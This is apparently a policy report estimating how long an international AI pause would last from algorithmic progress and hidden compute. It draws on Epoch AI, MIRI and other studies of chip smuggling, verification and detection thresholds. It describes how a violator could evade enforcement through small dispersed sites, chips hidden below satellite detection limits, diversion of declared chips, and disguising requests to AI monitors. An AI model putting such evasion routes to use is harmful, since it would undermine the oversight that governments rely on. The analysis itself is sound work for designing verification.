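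Governments could try to lower g by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests reviewing training on monitored clusters for new methods and checking training data for prohibited improvements. Neither measure would cover research in a secret data centre. The relevant g is the violator's, which includes what it can learn from others and what it discovers itself. A strict regime might therefore slow public progress sharply but slow the violator's progress less.

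Even so, a newly published method is worse than a new chip in one respect, because algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not, as *Additional research for Plan A* argues. Plan A therefore deliberately relies on more compute for progress and heavily limits algorithmic progress. A monitored data centre can add a million chips without changing h for a hidden programme elsewhere, but if its researchers publish a way to train with half the compute, every violator who reads it benefits immediately.

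Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. Suppose that a year's new methods divide the compute needed by 3 in the largest runs but by only 1.5 in the much smaller runs that a violator could carry out. An observer who measured progress at the frontier would use g = 3 and predict that a pause with R = 1,000 would hold for 6.3 years. The correct value for the violator would be g = 1.5, so the pause would actually hold for 17 years. The observer could instead overestimate how long the pause would hold if researchers who were short of compute during it concentrated on methods for small runs.

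Finally, a new method could suddenly reduce the compute needed. A tenfold reduction on top of the usual progress shortens the pause by 3.3 years at g = 2, but how much warning governments get depends on when it happens. With R = 1,000, a discovery at the end of the first year would leave them more than five years to find additional chips or agree on stricter rules. By the end of the seventh year, the violator would need only 7.8 times the compute it has, so the same discovery would end the pause at once. Averages of past progress already include some jumps, so adding another to a measured g could count the same thing twice. But a large jump near the end could still cut short a pause planned around a long-run average. To last ten years at g = 2 despite one tenfold discovery beyond the usual trend, a pause would have to begin with R at 10,240 instead of 1,024.

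## Estimating how fast training efficiency would improve during a pause

A pause that begins with R = 1,000 lasts ten years if g is 2 and three years if g is 10. Published estimates of the current g include both values, and they cover years when companies kept increasing their spending on AI. Judging the ten-year figure therefore requires estimating the current g and then how much a pause would change it.

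### Two ways to measure training efficiency

The simpler method is to choose a level of capability, note how much compute the first model used to reach it, and look for later models that reached it with less. The yearly fall in compute gives g. But few models are comparable. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would make g about 244 million, which is implausible.

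The other method fits an equation to many models at once. In its simplest form,

capability = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × years

Here a is the number of points a model gains from ten times as much compute, and b is the number it gains from a year of better methods and data. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls each year by a factor of

g = 10^(b/a)

Suppose that ten times as much compute adds ten points and a year of progress adds five. Then g is 3.2. If ten times as much compute actually adds only five points, g is 10 with the same yearly progress. A modest error in estimating the effect of compute therefore causes a large error in g. Such errors are likely because compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

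The equation also falsely assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that growth might be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate. Both methods are also less reliable because companies often keep their training compute secret.

### What the measurements give

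The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. That makes g about 2.8, which later work usually rounds to 3. The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but not post-training, in which developers refine the model, for instance with reinforcement learning. At this rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

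Studies of newer models mostly give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both methods, and its main statistical estimate is 6. It also compares models with nearly the same training compute and finds a median gain of about 0.4 units of capability a year on its own scale, which corresponds to b in the equation above.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and draws a separate line for each level of capability. The median line gives 16× per year, and a weighted average gives about 60×. The large gap between these two figures suggests that the data are noisy.

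The table gives the main estimates of g. Except for MIRI's own figures, the numbers and intervals are as Epoch AI lists them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
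| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | Mostly pre-training | 10 | 2 to 400 (range of estimates) |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | Pre-training and post-training | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | Pre-training and post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Three other figures are close together at the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares a halving time of eight months with two from other sources: six months, from a guess by Amodei that g is about 4, and seven and a half months, from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the efficiency of inference, which can improve at a different rate from that of training. It starts from the falling price of running models that anyone can download, and divides out the fall in hardware prices.

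The highest figures may also include gains that a violator could not fully use. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. One way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation would help a violator match the pre-pause frontier, but would help much less in passing it, because there would be no stronger model to copy.

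In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter considers the result an overestimate even for catch-up progress, but thinks 3× per year is too low. The discussion also addresses the concern that a few unusual models drive the result. Three capability levels that don't include those models still give rates of 16× to 26× per year.

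Progress may have sped up since these studies. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a graph released by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which shows "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so. The graph tracks pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss also falls when companies use more compute, so we cannot tell from the graph alone how much of the acceleration came from efficiency.

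### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

Most of these estimates treat a year's progress as a single number that applies to small and large training runs alike. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They replaced individual components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Together they cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of model, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

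The biggest change was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 77-fold with the compute typical of 2017 to 352-fold with that of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains in their reconstruction. The other improvements together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

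Their total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold and 2.8-fold a year in the study by Ho and colleagues. The yearly rates are closer than they appear, because 22,000-fold over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year.

If this account is right, much of the past improvement came from using a few inventions in ever larger training runs, a trend that a violator with a fixed number of hidden chips could not continue. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A series of these models appears to become 63 per cent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs as training runs grow, but the models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the yearly improvement against that baseline is zero. We therefore could not use a g of 1.63 measured against LSTMs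 to estimate how fast a violator who already had the best methods could improve.

The study's results for very small runs don't apply to a secret government programme, though. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues think total progress over the period could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. But 10,000 H100s running for a year would perform roughly 10²⁶ operations, ten billion times as many. A violator of that size would already benefit from methods that work best in large runs, but it would lack the growing supply of compute that made this benefit increase every year.

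The extrapolation is also weakly supported. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach the frontier. The experiments also did not cover training data or post-training. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains most of the recent progress, partly because models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Companies could keep improving data during a pause, so efficiency gains might continue for longer than Gundlach's results imply.

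### Research with less compute, money and talent

A pause would also reduce the effort put into finding better methods. Companies could no longer fund the research by selling improved models, and many researchers would presumably find other work.

Economic models of AI progress suggest that this matters a great deal. In the version Epoch AI describes, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, where r measures the returns to research. Older estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, but they assume that g is 3, and faster progress would imply a higher r.

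Suppose r is 2 and total effort had been doubling every year before the pause, which makes g equal to 4. If yearly effort then stayed at its last level, efficiency would rise about 63-fold in ten years, equivalent to a constant g of 1.5. If yearly effort fell to a tenth of its last level, efficiency would less than triple over the decade. The model is crude, since it combines researchers, money and experiments in one quantity and ignores sudden discoveries. But it suggests that g would drop considerably even if research only stopped growing.

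The need to test ideas at large scale would probably also slow progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it by 1,000 in a run of 10²⁵. A team limited to the small run would see a modest improvement and might not pursue the method. Conversely, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, people in the industry say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. A violator would therefore have to use some of its scarce compute for tests, or risk a whole training run on an unproven method.

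The main evidence against a large slowdown comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute was used to develop them. Limiting developers to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, would still have allowed half of these innovations. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

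This conflicts with Gundlach's results less than it seems to, because Barnett counts innovations, and half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the gains. On Gundlach's account, a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, so the share of gains that required large experiments depends mainly on whether those few did. The most important one, the Transformer, apparently did not. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced it, trained its models on a single machine with eight GPUs. Small teams can therefore make important discoveries, though they may not learn how important until someone tests them at scale.

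Barnett also finds that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubles every year. If that continued, the requirement would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, and a fixed compute limit would block a growing share of new innovations.

DeepSeek-V3 shows what a company can achieve with limited hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with the 30.8 million used for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on better chips and performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even if the figures are right, a run of that size would occupy more than 1,900 chips for two months, and the GPU-hours exclude earlier experiments. The example shows that a shortage of chips does not stop progress, but it is little evidence of what a programme with only a handful of chips could achieve.

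### Existing models as researchers

In the past, having fewer human researchers would have meant less research. During a pause, existing AI models, which are already quite capable, could do some of the missing researchers' work.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a sign of the same trend inside OpenAI, where contributors to the coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

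AI that is good at research tasks does not automatically make research faster. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

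In an interview published by The News International at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two accounts are compatible if AI help offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, keeping progress on trend when it would otherwise slow. Conditions may also have changed between the analysis and the interview. The October finding is more useful for estimating g because it rests on measurements, but it comes from a company with plenty of compute for experiments.

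Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms. Forethought thinks this could produce far more advanced systems within months of AI taking over all AI research. It sees plausible ways around two obstacles, the limited number of experiments researchers can run in parallel and the months it takes to train each new model.

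Epoch AI's Anson Ho is more sceptical. If companies automated AI research, he thinks there would be a roughly 15 per cent chance of efficiency improving by five orders of magnitude in a single year. At that speed, a pause with R = 1,000 would end after about seven months.

A working pause would interrupt the feedback loop, however. The loop speeds up only if someone trains better models, and nobody could do that on the permitted chips. The approved models would improve only through better tools and instructions. A violator could train better AI researchers on its hidden chips, but this would use compute it also needed for the forbidden model.

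The number of AI researchers could grow, because every new inference-only chip can run more copies of an approved model. A hardwired pause would therefore add research labour while reducing the number of chips available for experiments. In the model above, research effort has to keep growing for g to stay constant, and millions of additional AI researchers might provide some of that growth, though how much is unclear. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up, coordinating and recombining their work may hold back even fully automated research.

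The boost depends heavily on when the pause starts. Models that need a person to guide most of their work would probably raise g a little. If governments waited until models could run a research programme on their own, g could be high from the first day, and freezing the models would not bring it down.

### Restricting the research itself

Governments could try to lower g directly by limiting research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher examines how they could enforce such limits, using the MIRI draft agreement he wrote with colleagues as his example.

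The draft distinguishes controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, from banned research. A ban might cover the design of better AI chips, as well as work on general capabilities and on spreading training over many sites. Scher's paper leaves the exact boundaries open and describes 28 possible measures, which the table summarizes.

| What governments would restrict | How they could check | Where the check can fail |
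|---|---|---|
| Secret state projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical evidence |
| Research at known AI companies | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Companies might withhold code or trick the AI that reviews it |
| Experiments on monitored chips | Classifying workloads, reviewing training code | Unmonitored chips are beyond its reach |
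| Research by AI models | Checking prompts and outputs, allowing only approved models | Users can disguise their requests, and no test can prove that a model is unable to do research |
| Better training data | Logging and reviewing the data | It is hard to define or recognise a prohibited improvement |
| Publishing new methods | Review before publication | Important secrets may be small and easy to leak |

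Some of these measures have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections of any facility at short notice, though no member has ever done so. An American programme offers people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 per cent of the money the government collects, and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010.

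AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and chip-use data. They could probably enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on research by autonomous AI systems, at companies that had declared themselves.

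Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A ban would still make secret research harder as long as the research depended on people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, so governments would have a fairly limited group to watch. Once AI models could do the research, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

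Fear of punishment would also reduce the number of people willing to take part. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure is a worldwide average, and a government that decided to cheat might increase its own effort. The ban would affect such a project mostly by leaving it with fewer published ideas to use.

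For the same reason, openness conflicts with enforcement. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains that under Plan A, governments would make research transparent and allow training only in audited clusters. Transparency helps each side see what the other is doing, but if the results are public, it also helps anyone with hidden chips. Review before publication would avoid this, but it would seriously restrict computer science, where researchers often share code and results as they go. Scher's closest comparisons are American laws that classify nuclear weapons designs by default and allow the government to keep patent applications secret.

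How much a ban would harm legitimate science would depend on which research governments prohibited. That is hard to decide because a technique that halves the cost of training a medical model may also halve the cost of training a forbidden one. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher acknowledges how hard it is to tell harmless work from dangerous work. His paper also warns that governments could misuse the powers a ban gives them for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A narrow ban would reduce these dangers, but would probably leave more ways to improve training.

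A milder proposal from IFP, an American think tank, would set thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would offer it incentives to move computing power and talent to other work, such as new applications of existing models. This might slow the growth of research at companies that respond to incentives, but a hostile government would have no reason to take part.

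The October report's main proposal concerns hardware, and Krueger writes that "we need to target the chips themselves". The plan would still slow research indirectly, because researchers would have fewer training chips for experiments as governments retired the old ones. If governments added no limits on research, a ten-year estimate would require either that the chip shortage reduce g or that the compute ratio be large enough for the pause to last ten years even with a high g.

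### Low, middle and high values

The values of g below are judgements based on the evidence above, and the durations are illustrative and assume R = 1,000. None of these figures come from the working group.

| Case | g | What would have to be true | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | Research effort stops growing, and most past gains depended on larger training runs | 17.0 years |
| Middle | 3 | Progress falls well below today's best estimate but returns to its historical rate | 6.3 years |
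| High | 10 | A violator keeps up the rate that Epoch AI considers most likely at present | 3.0 years |

The low value is plausible if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the past, governments can keep research effort from growing, and AI models make up for little of the lost human effort.

For g to take the middle value, the shortage of compute and the lack of stronger models to copy would have to cancel out a good part of the recent acceleration. Existing models would keep g from falling further. This seems the most reasonable starting point for a pause that begins soon and restricts research only loosely, but the evidence does not rule out either of the other cases.

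The high value would be most likely if better data accounts for most recent progress, since improving data may depend less on ever larger training runs, or if AI models could already do most research when the pause began. The rate could be higher than this. At a rate of 50, the top of Epoch AI's interval for the current rate, the pause would last less than two years.

With a compute ratio R of 1,000, a pause lasts ten years only if g, the factor by which training efficiency improves each year, averages no more than 2. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for current progress, so the ten-year estimate holds only if progress slows markedly or the compute ratio is much larger.

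A slowdown might also come too late to make much difference. When a pause begins, companies will have ideas they have not yet used in a large training run, and existing models may help develop them. If g stayed at 10 for the first two years and then fell to 1.5, a violator would close most of the gap in those two years, and the pause would last 7.7 years instead of the 17 it would last if g were 1.5 from the start.

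## Estimating how much computing power could stay hidden

The other input to the duration calculation is the compute ratio, R, which depends mainly on how many training chips a violator could keep. Krueger estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. A violator could hide some of the rest, perhaps across many small sites. It could also misuse declared chips or make new ones in secret.

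In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for enforcing international limits on AI and asked which kinds of enforcement would fail first as training needs fewer chips. They expect inspectors to keep control of declared chips and of new chips leaving the factories, but they expect finding hidden chips to become unmanageable.

### What one chip in a thousand amounts to

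Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate total sales since 2022 at about 20 million. If 0.1 per cent of these stayed hidden, a violator would have 20,000.

Suppose the largest training run before the pause used 5 per cent of the world's chips, or about a million H100-equivalents. The violator would have a fiftieth of the chips it needed, so R would be 50, not 1,000. It would have to wait 3.6 years at g = 3, or 9.6 years at g = 1.5, before it could start a run that matched the old frontier. The table gives illustrative results, in years, for other hidden shares.

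| Share hidden | H100-equivalents | R | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 500 | 15.3 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 50 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 3% | 600,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If 0.1 per cent of the chips stay hidden, the pause lasts ten years only if g averages 1.48 or less. If the forbidden model needed ten times as much effective compute as the old frontier model, g could be as high as 1.86. Both values are below Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for current progress. The working group's two figures are therefore compatible only if progress slows sharply, if the forbidden model is far beyond the old frontier, or if governments leave well under 0.1 per cent of the chips hidden.

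The 5 per cent assumption may also overstate how long the pause could last. *The Closing Window* says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. If a run used 100,000 H100-equivalents, R would be 5, and the pause would last 1.5 years at g = 3 or 4.0 years at g = 1.5. Frontier runs have probably grown since companies trained the models behind that range, but so has the world's stock of chips.

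If the original run took three months and a violator was willing to train for a year, R would fall from 50 to 12.5. At g = 3, the secret run could start after 2.3 years instead of 3.6, but it would take nine months longer, so the model would be ready only about six months sooner. At g = 1.5, the model would be ready 2.7 years sooner.

Chip failures would instead lengthen the pause. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year and R was 50, the pause would last 4.5 years at g = 3 and 21.5 years at g = 1.5. With the longer run, it would last 2.9 and 13.9 years. Failures matter so much at g = 1.5 because they cancel more than half of each year's gain in efficiency.

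But 20 per cent a year probably overstates the loss. IFP reports that earlier generations of AI chips stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, although Nvidia had already released a newer generation. Companies retire chips largely because better ones come out, and no better training chips would come out during a pause.

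### Chips missing from the records

Governments would begin with sales records and owners' declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten show that public data from Epoch AI already links 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China, without a named owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

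A million chips is 50 times as many as the 0.1 per cent and enough for the whole frontier run in the example. But chips that outside researchers can't trace aren't necessarily being hidden. Governments could order manufacturers to hand over serial numbers and order owners to show inspectors every chip.

Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres used permits, company documents and satellite images, and identified sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips. The survey was limited to the largest facilities, so a full search would find many more.

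Because so few companies make these chips, governments could at least work out how many were missing by subtracting the number inspectors had seen from the number produced. The weak point would be chips that owners said they had scrapped. If owners reported scrapping 1 per cent of the stock and had no proof, 200,000 H100-equivalents would be in doubt, ten times the amount allowed under the 99.9 per cent figure.

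Smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips can go missing from the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Even the low end of the interval is more than ten times the 0.1 per cent.

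The estimate combines two methods. For the first, Epoch AI started with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and journalists, went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. It reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to about 530,000 on the assumption that outsiders detect about a quarter of the smuggling, though the share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000.

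The two results are reasonably close, but neither is precise. Nearly 90 per cent of the alleged diversion comes from two cases. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold far fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

These chips were smuggled past American officials, but selling them is legal in China, and dealers advertise them. The Chinese government could therefore probably find most of them if it joined a pause in good faith. If it wanted to cheat, though, these would be the easiest chips to leave out of its declaration because, as *The Closing Window* notes, they may not appear in the financial and supply-chain records that investigators rely on.

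Other governments would struggle to notice the omission. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds so much variation in its estimate that it urges the US government to monitor cloud companies' operations, at least to learn how much compute China has. The interval for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about 65 times the 20,000 that matter here. So 99.9 per cent is a believable figure for what cooperating governments could find, but a rival would find it very hard to confirm.

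### What outsiders can see

If records don't reveal hidden data centres, inspectors have to look for the physical sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the detectable signs of a data centre weaken quickly as it gets smaller. The table summarises their findings for sites whose owners are not trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Data centres of at least this size |
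|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites can detect a site in the first row without the host country's permission. Aircraft can capture more detail, but a government can close its airspace to them. Electricity records can reveal a load that hardly varies between day and night, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. A 0.1 MW site would be hard to distinguish from millions of other medium-sized commercial customers.

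The 10 MW limit comes from a single public study that used software to search satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but a government hiding a site would try to remove the signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be hard to hide.

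The 20,000 chips in the example fall near the bottom of that range, so one undetected site could hold all of them. Governments would have to depend on records, informants and searches to find chips in storage, because none of these methods would detect them.

### Many small sites

MIRI's draft agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A violator might therefore keep its chips in smaller groups and train one model across all of them over the internet. The draft would also prohibit this, but an operator caught with one small group could deny that it was part of anything larger.

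MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks, based on published experiments and extended to sizes nobody has tried. In response to the results, MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. The new limit affects chips with more memory relative to their speed than an H100, because fewer of them can now be kept together without registration. Under this limit, the simulated violator had to spend nearly twice as much and use five times as many sites.

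A frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might report the operation. An inspection of one site might also reveal network traffic that led to others. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that the operation would stay secret.

That is convincing for an operation of that size, which could contain several hundred thousand chips, but less so for the number of chips that a good search would miss. At 16 chips per site, 20,000 chips would need only 1,250 sites. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered each year. With 20,000 sites, inspectors would find about 20 a year. With 1,250, they would have a 29 per cent chance of finding none in the first year, and a single discovery might not expose the rest.

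Scattering chips does not give a violator more of them, and it slows training because the connections between sites are poor. The smaller network would also have to wait years for better methods before it could train a frontier model, and if the wait were long enough, somebody would probably find at least part of it. Running the network only near the end would reduce that risk, but people who already knew about it could still reveal it.

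### Declared chips that do undeclared work

It is possible to know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that large American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Its estimate of how many of these Chinese companies rent ranges from 670,000 to about 9 million. Cloud companies don't publish the number and may not collect it.

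During a pause, the chips that governments had located would far outnumber the hidden ones, so misuse of even a small share of them could matter more than the hidden chips. If operators could divert 1 per cent of the declared stock without anyone noticing, they would have 200,000 H100-equivalents. In the example, R would then be 5 and the pause would last 1.5 years at g = 3.

Koopmanschap and Barten still consider this the more manageable problem. In their system, inspectors have continuous access to the chips, and cameras and sensors record activity. If doubts remain, inspectors can cut the power to the whole site and check that it stays off. This should work for any number of chips, but it would also end the services they provide, which *The Closing Window* points out would make a pause much more expensive.

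AI Frontiers proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies, a cheaper safeguard that governments could use without waiting years for engineers to perfect technical verification. The inspectors would probably notice a large secret training run, since it would involve many employees. But cloud companies own most of the chips, so governments would need inspectors there too. Inspectors at declared companies also wouldn't see a separate state project.

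Chips in military data centres are harder to account for. *The Closing Window* warns that states may refuse to include these sites in any tracking, and that even a government with nothing to hide would have to prove this to its rivals. If military sites held 0.5 per cent of the world's chips and the agreement exempted them, it could not cover 99.9 per cent of the stock, however well governments searched elsewhere. A possible compromise is to move AI chips out of these sites before inspections begin, though rivals would still want proof that none remained.

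### Secret factories

Each step in making advanced AI chips depends on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon wafers with light. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could monitor or halt production at every step.

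An EUV machine costs about $400 million, so its sale is hard to disguise. *AI breakout time* adds that anyone building such machines independently would first have to develop cutting-edge lasers and optics, each with its own suppliers and specialists that other governments could watch. According to *The Closing Window*, new chip manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. On that evidence, a country starting from nothing could not build a complete secret supply chain within a ten-year pause. Krueger also thinks making chips in secret would be extremely difficult.

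China already has some capacity to make AI chips, however. *Building the Pause Button*, a working paper by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes them with older lithography machines and that many are defective. Production volume is also limited. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or roughly 6 per cent of the world's stock, and that total includes legal imports as well as domestic production.

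Even an industry of that size could make enough chips to break a pause. Suppose a Chinese chip has a third of an H100's capacity and each wafer yields 20 working chips. Doubling a hidden stock of 20,000 H100-equivalents would take 60,000 chips, or 3,000 wafers, which a large factory can process in about a week. Packaging and memory would probably be harder to obtain than the wafers. The more realistic danger is therefore that a known factory diverts some of its output, which inspectors would have to be on site to prevent.

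A hardwired pause would make inspectors' work harder in one way and easier in another. Factories would stay open to produce inference-only chips, so inspectors would have to check which designs were being made instead of just confirming that production had stopped. But chips with a model wired into them may need little or no high-bandwidth memory. If so, governments could drastically cut production of that memory, and any large order would look suspicious.

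The effect of secret production depends on when it begins. In the example with R = 50 and g = 3, secret production of 20,000 H100-equivalents a year from the first day would shorten the pause from 3.6 years to 2.4. If the factory took five years to build, it would make no difference, because the original hidden chips would already be enough by then. At g = 1.5, the same factory would shorten the pause from 9.6 years to 7.0. Secret factories are therefore mainly a danger when training efficiency improves slowly, which is also when a ten-year pause is otherwise most achievable.

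### What a later start would change

Companies keep selling training chips until a pause begins, and some go to places where governments will later have trouble finding them. *The Closing Window* says that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, but predicts that the number of chips elsewhere will grow unless governments intervene. The absolute number matters because a violator needs a certain amount of compute, regardless of what share of the world's stock that is.

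This number can rise quickly through smuggling. By Epoch AI's central estimates, smugglers brought about 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The increase may not continue, because tighter American export controls partly caused it and those controls have since loosened on paper. But *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand, so a long public negotiation could enlarge the hidden stock.

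More efficient chips would also make sites harder to detect. The 10 MW limit applies to power, so if new chips did twice as much work per watt, a site just below the limit could hold nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which far more people own, but they expect that training could eventually move to those cards.

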